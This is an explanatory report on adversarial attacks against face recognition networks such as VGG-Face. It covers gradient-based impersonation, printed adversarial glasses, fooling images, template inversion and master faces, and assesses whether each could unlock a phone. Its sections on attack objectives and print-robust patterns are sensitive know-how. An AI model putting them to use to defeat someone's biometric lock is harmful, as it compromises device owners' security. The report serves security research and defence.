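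The three views lead to different defenses. Sharif and colleagues want face models to judge images more as people do, by the attributes of a face instead of the brightness of its pixels. Yang and colleagues suggest using their patches as training examples. Gilmer and colleagues recommend that designers also consider protection outside the model, such as Face ID's combination of several kinds of image. Extra sensors cost money and take up space, so hardening the model is attractive to makers of cheap phones, even though it can make the model less accurate with ordinary faces.

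## How small changes to an image defeat VGG-Face

Gilmer and colleagues agree with the researchers they criticise that small changes can fool a neural network. For faces, some of the clearest evidence comes from VGG-Face, a network that Oxford University's Visual Geometry Group published in 2015. Phone makers keep their face models private, but anyone can download VGG-Face, so researchers can trace how altered pixels lead it to the wrong name.

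### What VGG-Face is

In *Deep Face Recognition* (2015), Parkhi, Vedaldi and Zisserman tried to nearly match the best face recognition of the time with much less training data. They put Google's training set at 200 million images of 8 million people. Their own had about 2.6 million images of 2,622 celebrities, or roughly 1,000 each. To reduce human labour, they used simple classifiers to rank the pictures before annotators checked them.

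The network takes a 224 × 224 pixel colour picture of a face. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the input is 150,528 numbers. According to *VGG16*, a software guide from the Swiss research institute Idiap, the network has 16 layers and almost 135 million adjustable settings. In the first 13 layers, small filters slide across the picture and respond to local patterns, while pooling steps shrink the result. The last three layers are fully connected, so each unit receives every output of the layer before it. Sharif and colleagues say the same network has 39 layers, probably because they count the intermediate steps separately.

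The final layer produces one score for each of the 2,622 celebrities, and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With this output, VGG-Face identifies a face from a fixed list. The layer before the final one produces 4,096 numbers, which can serve as an embedding. Idiap stores these numbers from the enrolment pictures as templates and compares new pictures with them by cosine similarity. This lets the same network check a face against a template, as a phone does.

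The usual test was Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of 13,233 pictures of 5,749 people. A system has to decide whether two pictures show the same person. VGG-Face was right 98.95% of the time, which is about 63 mistakes in the standard 6,000 pairs. Parkhi and colleagues list Facebook's DeepFace at 97.35% and Google's FaceNet at 98.87%, or 99.63% with an extra alignment step.

These scores were impressive in 2015, but a phone needs a much lower rate of false matches. If VGG-Face wrongly matched strangers at the same rate as it failed to match photos of the same person, about one pair of strangers in a hundred would match. Android's guide lists a false acceptance rate of 1 in 50,000.

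### Why researchers attack it

A white-box attack requires the network's settings, and the Oxford group released them for non-commercial research. Vakhshiteh and colleagues note that several early face models, including DeepFace and FaceNet, used private, controlled or small training datasets, which made comparison difficult. VGG-Face was accurate, and because it was open, a second group could repeat an attack on the same network. It became a common target for new attacks, and later for tests of defences.

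VGG-Face is popular among researchers, but that doesn't mean that phones use it. Oxford University Innovation, the university's licensing company, offers the technology to businesses on its page *VGG-Face* but names no customers there. Apple and Microsoft describe other methods for their own systems. VGG-Face would also take up about 540 megabytes at four bytes per setting, and Vakhshiteh and colleagues mention that researchers later designed lighter networks to suit mobile devices. Evidence that a particular phone contains VGG-Face would have to come from its maker or from an examination of the phone.

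Researchers have also changed how they train face models. The basic method adjusts the network until it gives the right name a higher probability than the others. A margin loss is stricter and requires the right name to score higher by a clear distance. The best-known example, ArcFace (2019), measures that distance as an angle.

Suppose a picture's embedding lies 40 degrees from the right person's direction and 50 degrees from somebody else's. The basic method would give the right name. With a margin of 20 degrees, ArcFace would add 20 degrees to the right person's angle during training, making it 60. The wrong person would then appear closer, so training would adjust the network to move the embedding nearer to the right person's direction. Over many pictures, this draws images of the same person together and widens the gaps between people.

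Wider gaps suit a system that compares a similarity score with a threshold. They may also force an attacker to move an embedding further before it matches somebody else's. But the margin applies to the training pictures and guarantees nothing about pictures an attacker has altered. Vakhshiteh and colleagues list VGG-Face, ArcFace and a model similar to ArcFace, CosFace, among the models researchers have often attacked. The success rates measured on VGG-Face may not apply to the two newer models, although an attacker who has their settings can use the same kind of calculation.

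### Why tiny changes add up

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that faint noise could fool neural networks. They suspected this happened because the altered images were so improbable that training data would hardly ever include anything like them. Others blamed the highly non-linear way networks respond to their inputs.

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed something simpler in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). A linear unit, the basic component of a neural network, multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If x is the list of inputs, w the list of weights and η a change to the inputs, the new sum is

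w · (x + η) = w · x + w · η

An attacker who knows the weights can choose η to make the last term as large as possible. Where a weight is positive, the attacker raises the input by a small amount ε, and where it is negative, the attacker lowers the input by the same amount. Every one of these changes then pushes the sum upwards. With n inputs and an average weight size of m, the total shift is

w · η = ε × m × n

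No single input changes by more than ε, but the shift grows with the number of inputs.

A typical digital image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. The smallest possible change is therefore one level, or 1/255 of the full range, which people can't see. Suppose that a linear unit received all 150,528 input values of VGG-Face, and that its average weight size was 0.01, an invented figure. Changing every value by one level could shift its sum by

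(1/255) × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 5.9

For example, suppose this unit alone decides whether a face is the owner's, and converts its sum s into a probability with the standard formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A stranger's face with a sum of −4.6 gets a 1% probability of being the owner's. Adding 5.9 raises the sum to 1.3 and the probability to 79%.

Random noise of the same strength would do almost nothing. If each value went up or down by one level at the toss of a coin, most of the changes would cancel out. With weights of equal size, the typical shift would be

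(1/255) × 0.01 × √150,528 ≈ 0.015

which is nearly 400 times smaller. This is why a face model can cope with a grainy picture and still fail on a picture with fainter, calculated changes. It is also why the attacker needs to know the weights, or to have a good substitute for them.

The example simplifies VGG-Face considerably. Each filter in the first layer covers a patch of only 3 × 3 pixels, so it receives 27 values, and a change of one level could shift its sum by only about 0.001. The explanation therefore has to apply to the whole network. Over a very small range, the final score changes almost in proportion to the change in each input value. The gradient lists how strongly the score responds to each value, as the weights do for a single unit. Goodfellow and colleagues' single-step method uses this by changing every pixel value by the same small amount, up or down according to the sign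 of its gradient.

The calculation also depends on the invented weight. If units with more inputs tend to have smaller weights, the shift grows more slowly than the formula suggests. Researchers have also disagreed about the linear explanation. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called it "currently generally accepted" but argued instead that the boundary between two classes can be tilted and lie very close to the real images, so that a short step in the right direction crosses it. The disagreement could matter for designing a better network, but an attacker can follow the gradient whichever explanation is right.

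### How the attacker finds the right change

Impersonation on a network with a fixed list means raising the probability of one chosen name. Sharif and colleagues write this as a search for the change r that makes a quantity called the loss as small as possible. In simplified notation, the loss is

loss(r) = −log p(target | x + r)

Here x is the attacker's picture, x + r is the altered picture, and p is the probability the network assigns to the target. The loss is 4.6 when p is 1%, 0.69 when it is 50%, and 0.01 when it is 99%. For dodging, the attacker instead makes the loss for their own name as large as possible.

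Szegedy and colleagues added a second term that penalised large changes, to steer the search towards changes nobody could see. Sharif and colleagues' basic formula for impersonation has no such penalty. Their changes to whole faces were still very small, which suggests that the search did not have to move far from the attacker's original picture to find one that VGG-Face labels as the target.

They looked for r by gradient descent, which improves an initial guess in many small steps. At each step, the attacker calculates the gradient g, which shows how the loss would respond to a slight increase in each pixel value. The attacker then moves every value in the direction that lowers the loss:

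r ← r − α × g

The number α sets the size of the step. If making one pixel redder would raise the loss, the step makes it a little less red. The method can get stuck on a mediocre solution, but Sharif and colleagues say it often finds useful ones in practice. They ran at most 300 steps because more brought little benefit.

Engineers train neural networks with nearly the same calculation. During training, they hold the picture fixed and adjust the network's settings to lower the loss, whereas an attacker adjusts the picture and leaves the settings unchanged. Any network that engineers can train this way therefore also has the gradients a white-box attacker needs, so its maker can't simply leave them out.

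A laptop can do the calculation. Sharif and colleagues report that one step took about 53 seconds on a MacBook Pro when they optimised a pattern over about 30 pictures at once, so 300 steps took about 4.4 hours. They add that the time grows in proportion to the number of pictures. For one picture, the same laptop would need about nine minutes.

A phone has no list of names, so an attack on face unlock needs a different objective. If F(x + r) is the embedding of the altered picture and t is the owner's template, the attacker would look for the change that makes

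similarity(F(x + r), t)

as large as possible, and could stop once it passed the threshold. The steps are the same as before, except that the gradient now describes how each pixel value affects the similarity score.

In the earlier example, the stranger's embedding (1, −2, 2) had a similarity of 0.44 to the template (2, 1, 2), and the threshold was 0.8. If a few steps raise the stranger's second number from −2 to −1 and leave the others unchanged, the similarity rises to 0.68. If further steps raise the second number to 0, the similarity reaches 0.89, as high as the owner's in good light, and the phone unlocks. The attacker can't set these numbers directly, so they use the gradient to find which pixel changes will move the embedding in the right direction.

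A thief would have to estimate the template t from a photo of the owner, and an attack that matches the estimate may still miss the template. A similarity of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. Suppose the photo's embedding lies 27 degrees from the template (a similarity of 0.89) and the attack brings the thief's embedding to within 18 degrees of the photo's (0.95). The thief's embedding could then be anywhere from 9 to 45 degrees from the template, and at 45 degrees the phone would stay locked. To be sure of unlocking it, the thief would need an embedding within about 10 degrees of the photo's, a similarity of 0.99. A clearer photo of the owner would make this easier.

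### The eight digital experiments

Sharif and colleagues first tested their attacks without a camera, by changing the pixels of stored pictures. They used three networks. The first was VGG-Face, which recognises 2,622 celebrities. It couldn't recognise the researchers, who would take part in later tests with printed glasses, so the team also trained one network to recognise 10 people and another to recognise 143.

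Both of the smaller networks were based on VGG-Face. The researchers copied its first 37 layers (by their count), added a new final part and trained only that part, using about 40 pictures of each person. On pictures set aside for testing, the 10-person network was right 97.43% of the time and the 143-person network 96.75%. Poor recognition of unaltered faces therefore doesn't explain why the attacks succeeded.

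For each experiment, the researchers randomly picked 20 attackers from the people the network could recognise, or used all ten people for the smallest network. They tried each attack on three pictures of the attacker. In the impersonation experiments, they also picked the targets at random.

| What the attacker could change | Aim | People on the network's list | Attackers | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
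| Whole face | Dodging | 2,622 | 20 | 100% |
| Whole face | Impersonation | 2,622 | 20 | 100% |
| Eyeglass frames | Dodging | 2,622 | 20 | 100% |
| Eyeglass frames | Dodging | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Eyeglass frames | Dodging | 143 | 20 | 100% |
| Eyeglass frames | Impersonation | 2,622 | 20 | 91.67% |
| Eyeglass frames | Impersonation | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Eyeglass frames | Impersonation | 143 | 20 | 100% |

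When the attacker could change the whole face, pixels on the face changed by an average of 1.7 levels, with a standard deviation of 0.93. In another experiment in the same paper, Sharif and colleagues measure the change to a pixel by adding the changes to its red, green and blue values. If they did so here too, each value changed by an average of about 0.6 of a level. Either way, a person would probably see no difference between the original and the altered picture. The researchers had to multiply one of the changes by 20 to make it visible in print.

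For the other six experiments, the researchers drew a pair of eyeglass frames on each picture and let the search change only the colours of the frames. The frames covered about 6.5% of the image (roughly 3,260 of its 50,176 pixels), and the search could change those pixels by any amount. In one example, the network recognised the actress Reese Witherspoon with a probability of 1 in the original picture, but identified her as the actor Russell Crowe when the coloured frames were added.

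The linear calculation roughly shows why an attack on a small area needs larger colour changes. The frames contain about 9,800 of the 150,528 input values. With the same invented weights, changing each of those by one level would shift the sum by only about 0.4. The attacker would have to change each value by about 15 levels to reach 5.9. A change of that size is easily visible, but coloured glasses frames are not unusual.

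Coloured frames also fall outside the size limit that Gilmer and colleagues criticised. Akhtar, Mian and colleagues likewise note in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) that this limit leaves out visible patterns confined to one part of an image.

The only experiment with failures was impersonation with frames on the full list of 2,622 celebrities. With 20 attackers and three pictures each, 55 of the 60 attempts succeeded (91.67%). Sharif and colleagues suggest that the long list made the task harder. As the search moves a picture from one person towards another, it may have to pass through regions where the network recognises somebody else. They didn't test this explanation separately.

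The perfect scores come from small samples. Three pictures of the same person aren't independent, so an experiment with 20 attackers is closer to 20 independent trials than to 60. Even if the true success rate were only 86%, 20 successes in a row would happen about one time in twenty. The three networks also share most of their layers. The experiments are strong evidence that VGG-Face and its close relatives are vulnerable when the attacker controls the pixels, but they aren't three separate confirmations that face models in general are vulnerable.

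### From a list of names to a locked phone

A fixed list of people can make an impersonation look more convincing than it is. Suppose a network with ten people on its list gives the target a score of 2 and each of the others a score of 1. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 23% for the target and about 8.5% for each of the others. The impersonation counts as a success because the target ranks first, even though the network assigns a 77% probability to the face belonging to someone else.

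Even so, picking a name from a list is closely related to matching a template. In the last layer of a network like VGG-Face, each name has its own list of weights, and its score is the product of those weights and the embedding, plus a constant. The weights therefore act rather like a template, and raising a name's score tends to turn the embedding towards them. An attacker who can do that could reasonably expect to turn the embedding towards a real template too. The digital experiments support this, but Sharif and colleagues didn't measure similarity to a template, so we can't tell from their success rates how often the attack would clear a phone's threshold.

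In some respects, the experiments were harder than an attack on a phone would be. The network had learned to recognise all the attackers, so the search had to overcome the network's tendency to identify them correctly. Sharif and colleagues believe that this makes impersonation more difficult. A phone has not learned to recognise a thief. They also suggest that the long list of celebrities may have interfered in the experiment with failures. If they are right, a phone lacks that obstacle too, because it does not have to choose among thousands of other people.

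The networks were trained on dozens or hundreds of pictures of each target, and their final layers contained weights specific to that person. A phone's owner, by contrast, enrols in a few moments, usually long after the maker has finished training the face model. It isn't clear whether this makes the owner easier or harder to imitate, because the experiments used only people whose faces were in the training data.

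The researchers' biggest advantage over a phone thief was still their access to VGG-Face's settings and the image's pixels. Sharif and colleagues present the digital experiments as a preliminary test. They reason that an attacker who fails even with control over the pixels will probably fail in front of a camera too. Success means only that the attack deserves a more realistic test, such as their own experiments with printed glasses or their separate attack on Face++, a commercial service whose internals they couldn't see.

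Not every face system is a neural network with convenient gradients. The histogram method that Microsoft describes for Windows 10, for example, may be more awkward to attack. But Sharif and colleagues got around a similar obstacle in the Viola-Jones detector, an older program that finds faces in pictures without identifying them. The detector makes a series of yes-or-no decisions, which have no useful gradient. The researchers replaced each decision with a smooth curve that approximated it, followed the curve's gradient, and hid the face from the real detector in 19 of 20 pictures.

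Hiding a face from the detector doesn't unlock a device, and the detector's settings were public. The mean change, about 16 levels per pixel summed over the three colours, was much larger than in the attack on VGG-Face, and it was plainly visible in some pictures. The result is only a reason not to assume that an older or simpler method is safe just because an attacker can't calculate its gradient directly.

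Of the two digital attacks on VGG-Face, the one that changed the whole face succeeded slightly more often but is less useful to a thief. Sharif and colleagues call it "far from practical", since a person probably can't alter their skin by exactly the right one or two levels at every point. The other attack used eyeglass frames with a pattern that somebody could print and wear.

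## Images that match a face but mean nothing to a person

The altered pictures in Sharif and colleagues' experiments still showed a face. A neural network can also label an image with high confidence when people see only static or wallpaper. If a face recognition model matched such an image to a phone's owner, a thief could in principle unlock the phone with a pattern that nobody would recognise as a face.

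### Why a network accepts nonsense

Face models learn to tell people apart. Nearly all their training pictures show faces, so training doesn't correct their mistakes on a picture of a carpet. The network still computes an embedding for the carpet, because its arithmetic works on any picture of the right size, and that embedding could be close to the embedding of someone's face.

A network that picks from a list of names has the same gap, because the list usually has no entry for "none of these". Suppose that a patch of static gives one name a score of 12 and nine other names a score of 2 each. With softmax, the probability of the first name is

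e¹² / (e¹² + 9 × e²) ≈ 0.9996

or 99.96%. This means only that the first name fits much better than the other nine, and it may still fit badly.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, explain the problem using the difference between discriminative and generative models. A discriminative model learns p(y | x), the probability of a label y given an image x. It divides all possible images among its labels, and the region for a label can be much larger than the part that real examples occupy. An image deep inside that region can therefore get a very confident label without resembling any training picture. A generative model would also learn p(x), the probability of the image itself, and could lower its confidence in the label when p(x) was low. The generative models of the time couldn't handle large collections of varied photos, so the researchers couldn't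 test this remedy.

### Patterns that fooled object and digit networks

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune attacked AlexNet, which sorts photos into 1,000 categories of objects and animals, and LeNet, which reads handwritten digits. They used an evolutionary algorithm that keeps the image with the highest confidence so far in each category, then repeatedly picks one of these images and changes it at random. If the network gives the new image a higher confidence in any category than the image kept for that category, the new image replaces the old one. This requires the network's confidence values but not its gradients.

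In one version, the algorithm changed individual pixels, starting from random noise. In the other, it changed a formula that calculates each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetrical or repeating patterns.

| Network | What the algorithm changed | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (digits) | Pixels | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet (digits) | Formula | 200 | 99.99% |
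| AlexNet (objects) | Pixels | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet (objects) | Formula | 5,000 | 88.11% |

The images labelled as digits looked nothing like handwriting. AlexNet was harder to fool with static, but the algorithm still found images that scored at least 99% for 45 categories. The formula patterns did far better, with a median confidence close to that of natural photos. The researchers also followed the gradient, as in the attacks on VGG-Face, but started from a nearly featureless image. They reached 99.99% confidence with pictures that were still mostly unrecognisable.

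The researchers had hoped to produce recognisable images. With hindsight, some of the patterns do contain a clue. The "baseball", for example, has red stitching on a white background but no ball. Many patterns repeat such a detail, and removing some of the copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly. They infer that the networks relied more on small and medium-sized features than on an object's overall structure.

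Some patterns also fooled a network that wasn't used to make them. AlexNet and GoogLeNet gave the same label to 20.7% of the images evolved on GoogLeNet and 17.3% of those evolved on AlexNet. Adding the patterns to the training data as a separate category helped AlexNet, whose median confidence in newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. It didn't help LeNet, even after 15 rounds of retraining.

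AlexNet's confidence was also lower for patterns meant to be cats or dogs. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune suggest that it may have been harder to fool because it had trained on many pictures of these animals. If so, a face model should also be harder to fool, since it trains almost entirely on faces. They also suggest that a pattern for one breed had to avoid scoring highly for all the similar breeds. That obstacle wouldn't exist on a phone. They mention face recognition only as a possible target, with the example of someone using static to fool a security camera.

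### The same weakness in a face model

Zhmoginov and Sandler (2016), in *Inverting face embeddings with convolutional neural networks*, came close to running this test on faces, although they wanted realistic pictures. They took an embedding from FaceNet and used FaceNet's gradients to search for an image that would produce the same embedding. Their version of FaceNet turned 150,528 input values into 128 numbers. If the network were linear, fixing those 128 numbers would leave at least 150,400 independent ways to change the picture without changing its embedding.

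Most images with the right embedding are therefore unrecognisable as the person. Zhmoginov and Sandler describe them as random noise or jumbled glimpses of faces. To get a recognisable person, they had to penalise abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels and steer the image towards a guide picture of a face. Strengthening the penalty made the result easier to recognise but moved its embedding further from the target. This is good evidence that a meaningless image can match a face model's record of a person. But the researchers had the network's settings and the target embedding, and they fed the image directly into the network instead of showing it to a camera.

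*Harnessing Unrecognizable Faces for Improving Face Recognition* (Deng, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) found that the embeddings of blurred, dark or partly covered faces gathered in one cluster, away from those of recognisable people, rather than scattering along the boundaries between people. Such an image is therefore more likely to match another bad image than a template made from clear pictures, so a thief probably can't unlock a phone with random bad pictures.

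Deng and colleagues use the cluster to decide when a system should answer "unsure". If c is the average embedding of the unrecognisable images and f is the embedding of a new picture, the picture's recognisability is

e = 1 − similarity(c, f)

A low recognisability score means that the picture lies close to the cluster. Using the score reduced errors considerably on ordinary test pictures, but it wouldn't stop a pattern computed to match the owner. The score is calculated only from the embedding, so any image that reproduced the owner's embedding would also get the owner's score.

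### Reconstructing a face from a template or from scores

An attacker without a photo of the owner might try to recover the face from the recognition system. Fredrikson and colleagues demonstrated one method, model inversion, on face recognition in 2015. The attacker starts with a person's name and adjusts an image until the model assigns that name a high confidence. Template inversion starts with the stored embedding instead. *Approximating Optimal Morphing Attacks using Template Inversion* (2024) reports in its overview that many newer methods use an image generator, so the result looks like a real face.

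*On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates* (2017) describes how an attacker could print the reconstructed face, turn it into a mask or inject it behind the camera. It also distinguishes an easier test, which compares the reconstruction with the picture that produced the template, from a harder one, which compares it with another picture of the same person. *Fingerprint Template Invertibility* (2022) reports that, at a false acceptance rate of 0.1%, reconstructions from one earlier face method matched the original picture 95.20% of the time and another picture of the person 58.05% of the time.

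Someone who stole a phone's own template would face a task like the easier test, because the phone would compare the reconstruction with that same template. A template leaked from another service would probably be less useful, since it would come from different pictures and perhaps a different face model. Both results also used a threshold that allows false matches at 50 times the rate of 1 in 50,000 given in Android's guide.

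The attacker first needs a template. *LBFTI* (2026), a newer inversion method, assumes that the template comes from a leaked database, an internal breach or an intercepted transmission. The attacker doesn't need to know how the face model works, and the reconstruction should also pass a model that wasn't used in training. But a phone keeps its template in protected hardware and doesn't need to send it anywhere to unlock.

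Razzhigaev, Kireev and colleagues (2021), in *Darker than Black-Box*, reconstruct faces without the template by submitting images to a model and using only the similarity scores it returns. The method in *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (2025) builds each candidate face by mixing standard components, which leaves far fewer numbers to adjust than changing every pixel. It still needs finely graded scores and about 40,000 queries per face.

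A locked phone doesn't show a score, so the thief can't tell whether a rejected image came close. The phone also requires the passcode after every five failed attempts, so making 40,000 queries would mean entering it about 8,000 times. A thief who knew the passcode could simply unlock the phone with it.

### Master faces

A master face is a single image meant to match many people, so the attacker needs neither a template nor a photo of the owner. The idea came from fingerprints. Some phone sensors read only part of a finger, and researchers had made artificial prints that matched many users. *Generating Master Faces for Use in Performing Wolf Attacks* (2020) applied the idea to faces. A person looking at a master face does see a face, but not that of anyone in particular.

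Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf (2021), in *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution*, used StyleGAN, a network that turns a list of 512 numbers into a realistic portrait. An evolutionary algorithm varied the numbers and kept those whose portraits matched the most people in Labeled Faces in the Wild. The researchers found nine faces by removing everyone the first face matched, searching for another face to match the remaining people, and repeating these steps.

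| Face model | One master face, tested on people outside the search | Nine master faces, tested on the people used in the search |
|---|---|---|
| Dlib | 21.56% | 63.92% |
| FaceNet | 16.60% | 43.82% |
| SphereFace | 17.60% | 44.15% |

At the threshold for FaceNet and SphereFace, about 0.1% of pairs of strangers would match, so a single master face matched more than 160 times as many people as an average stranger's face would. The results for nine faces are less convincing because the researchers chose the faces to match those same people. The collection is also only 22% women, so the percentages may not hold for phone owners in general.

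According to Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues in *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2021), master faces exploit crowded parts of a model's embedding space, where an image near the middle can match many people. Their examples were often boys or elderly men. They suggest that the models distinguished such people poorly because the training data contained few of them.

Faces may cluster in different places in another model. Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues (2022), in *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks*, tested both teams' published master faces on six newer face models, including ArcFace. At the 0.1% threshold, a master face matched on average between 0.01% and 0.31% of people, depending on the model and the collection of pictures. The similarity scores were much like those between ordinary strangers. The master faces failed even on Labeled Faces in the Wild,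 which both teams had used to make them, so the failure can't be explained by testing on unfamiliar people.

Terhörst and colleagues also argue that master faces will match a smaller share of people as models improve. They imagine a model that separates everyone perfectly and ask what share of people one image could match. If embeddings were points on a circle, the best image could match 12.5% of people at the threshold they chose for illustration. On a sphere, the share falls to 7.5%. As dimensions are added, the number of people the model can separate grows exponentially, while the number of people one image can match grows much more slowly. At the 128 or 512 dimensions that face models commonly use, the share becomes negligible.

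This calculation extrapolates from cases with 3 to 10 dimensions, and real models don't separate people perfectly. The experiment also didn't include computing new master faces for the six newer models, so some may exist. But a thief would have to use a face made on another model, which is what Terhörst and colleagues tested. A follow-up to the original attack, *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks* (2022), adds three-dimensional faces but leaves improving transfer between models to future research.

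*Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* (2023) describes a related attack in which an image looks like one person to human viewers but matches a chosen set of other people. The attacker needs pictures of those other people, so the attack lacks the main advantage of a master face.

### From a matching image to an unlocked phone

An image that matches the template still has to get through face detection, alignment and the anti-spoofing check, and on an iPhone usually the attention check as well. A pattern that got through all of these would need many of the features of a face, so it would be hard to keep it meaningless to a person.

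Shmelkin and colleagues found nine points in Dlib's embedding space that were close enough to match about 92% of the people in their collection. But when they turned those points into pictures, Dlib's detector found a face in only two, and none of the nine pictures matched more than about 2% of people. So they searched among StyleGAN's realistic portraits instead.

An image that people don't recognise as a face can fool a face detector. McCoyd and Wagner (2016), in *Spoofing 2D Face Detection*, attacked the Viola-Jones detector. They started with a real face and moved randomly chosen pixels towards a plain or textured background, undoing each change that made the detector stop finding a face. Their first images failed when they displayed them on a tablet and filmed them with a webcam. After they included the camera's blur and noise in the search, the detector found a face 97% of the time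 in one image that no longer looked like a face to people.

McCoyd and Wagner didn't test whether such an image could also match a particular person. Their search used only yes-or-no answers, which is all a phone gives, but it began with a face the detector already accepted. To use the same method on a locked phone, a thief would need to start with an image that unlocks it.

Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues tested master faces in front of a camera. They printed two of them on plain and photo paper, displayed them on a laptop, and photographed the prints and the screen with an iPhone XR's rear camera and a Canon camera. They ran the photographs through two face models on a computer. In 19 of 24 cases, the master face matched a larger share of people than the normal false match rate. On one model, for example, a plain-paper print photographed with the iPhone matched 17.9% of people, compared with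 a normal rate of 10.1%.

The experiment shows that a master face can still work after printing, but the iPhone served only as a camera. The models had no anti-spoofing check, and a phone that accepted one stranger in ten would be useless as a lock. At the strictest threshold Terhörst and colleagues tried, which lets 0.01% of strangers match, the highest average they found was 0.12% of people matched per master face. Even if five such faces all matched different people, they would match only about 0.6% of owners before the phone required its passcode. Android's guide calls for a threshold five times stricter than the 0.01% one.

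## Whether a perturbation survives printing and the camera

The coloured frames in the digital experiments were never printed. For a thief to wear one, a printer has to reproduce the pattern and a camera has to record it, and both alter the colours. Sharif and colleagues measured the colour error from printing and scanning a perturbation. It averaged 22.9 levels per pixel (standard deviation 38.22), about 13 times the average change of 1.7 levels they had made to whole faces. A camera across a room would probably do worse, because a scanner holds the paper flat under even light.

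An error larger than the perturbation doesn't necessarily erase it, because random errors mostly cancel out, like the coin-toss noise in the linear calculation. With the same invented weights, random errors of 22.9 levels would shift the sum by only about 0.35, while calculated changes of 1.7 levels would shift it by about 10. Kurakin and colleagues fooled a network with printed pictures whose changes were imperceptible, as Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2018) mention in *Adversarial Generative Nets*.

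Many of the errors introduced by printing and photographing a pattern aren't random. A printer replaces every colour it can't produce with one it can, and blur averages neighbouring pixels, which erases a pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next. Kurakin's changes also covered a whole printed picture, not a small part of a live face. A pattern for glasses therefore has to tolerate these errors.

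### A search that allows for errors

For the printed frames, Sharif and colleagues altered the calculation so that it favoured patterns likely to survive. In simplified notation, the search looks for the pattern r that makes this total as small as possible:

total(r) = Σ loss(x + r) + κ₁ × TV(r) + κ₂ × NPS(r)

The first term is the impersonation loss from the digital attack, summed over a set of photos x of the attacker. A pattern computed for one photo may depend on a shadow or a raised eyebrow in that photo. A pattern that works on thirty photos with slightly different poses is more likely to work on a new one. The researchers also shifted the frames by up to three pixels and rotated them by up to four degrees at each step of the search, because glasses don't sit in exactly the same place each time.

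TV stands for total variation, which measures how abruptly the colours change:

TV(r) = Σ √((rᵢ,ⱼ − rᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (rᵢ,ⱼ − rᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)²)

The total variation formula compares each pixel with its horizontal and vertical neighbours. For a single row, it adds up the sizes of the differences between neighbouring pixels. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a row of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 has a total variation of 0.2, while a row of 0, 1 and 0 has one of 2. A camera is unlikely to capture the second row accurately, so the search avoids such patterns unless they fool the model much better.

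NPS is the non-printability score. For a pixel of colour c, it multiplies together the distances from c to each colour p that the printer can produce:

NPS(c) = Π |c − p|

A pixel's score is the product of the distances between its colour and each printable colour, so a pixel whose colour is printable scores zero. Suppose a printer could produce only three greys, with brightnesses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. A pixel with a brightness of 0.5 would score 0, and a white pixel, with a brightness of 1, would score 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.08. The pattern's total score is the sum of its pixels' scores.

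The three terms conflict, because requiring a smooth pattern in printable colours leaves fewer ways to fool the face model. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ set the balance between them. Sharif and colleagues found values that worked but didn't have the computing time to try many others, so their results may understate what the method could do.

### Three researchers in printed glasses

Three of the researchers wore the finished glasses. Each tried to pass as one randomly chosen person on the 10-person network and another on the 143-person network. They took 30 to 50 photos for each attack in the windowless room, at a fixed distance from the camera, with slight changes of pose. The networks had recognised all three researchers in every photo taken without the glasses.

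| People on the network's list | Wearer | Target | Success without a threshold | Success with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Researcher A (man, 41) | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| 10 | Researcher B (woman, 24) | Researcher C | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| 10 | Researcher C (man, 24) | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% |
| 143 | Researcher A | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 | Researcher B | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% |
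| 143 | Researcher C | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

The last column matters more for unlocking a phone, where ranking first on a list isn't enough. To pass the threshold, the target's probability also had to exceed 0.85 on the smaller network and 0.90 on the larger one. Researcher A's glasses made the smaller network rank Jovovich first in nearly nine out of ten photos, but the probability was too low in almost half of those.

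Even with the threshold, the test was easier to pass than a phone's. At 0.90, the larger network still accepted 0.4% of impostors who made no effort to deceive it, or 1 in 250, which is 200 times the rate of 1 in 50,000 in Android's guide. When the researchers tried to bring the rate down to zero, the network accepted only 41.42% of genuine attempts. The smaller network reached zero at 0.85 while accepting 92.31% of genuine attempts, but ten people are too few to distinguish a rate of 1 in 50,000 from a considerably higher one.

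The outcome depended a lot on who was imitating whom. With a threshold, four of the six attacks worked at least some of the time. The other two never worked, including Researcher C's attempt to imitate Clive Owen, even though C wore larger frames that covered 10% of the image instead of 6%. Photos from one session resemble each other, so the results in the table are closer to six independent trials than to two hundred. Sharif and colleagues suspect that some people are hard for certain attackers to imitate, though they expect that refinements would help.

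### Glasses that look ordinary

The 2016 frames had blotchy, conspicuous colours. In 2018, Sharif and colleagues trained a neural network, the generator, to produce frames that looked like real designs. A second network learned to distinguish the generator's frames from pictures of real glasses found online. The generator learned to fool both that network and the face model.

Three members of the team tested the new glasses on four networks, two based on VGG-Face and two on another face model, OpenFace. They again stood at a fixed distance in a room without outside windows, but this time they moved their heads up and down, from side to side and in a circle. Across the 12 reported attacks, the networks classified the wearer as the target in an average of 69.70% of video frames, compared with 30.66% for the 2016 method.

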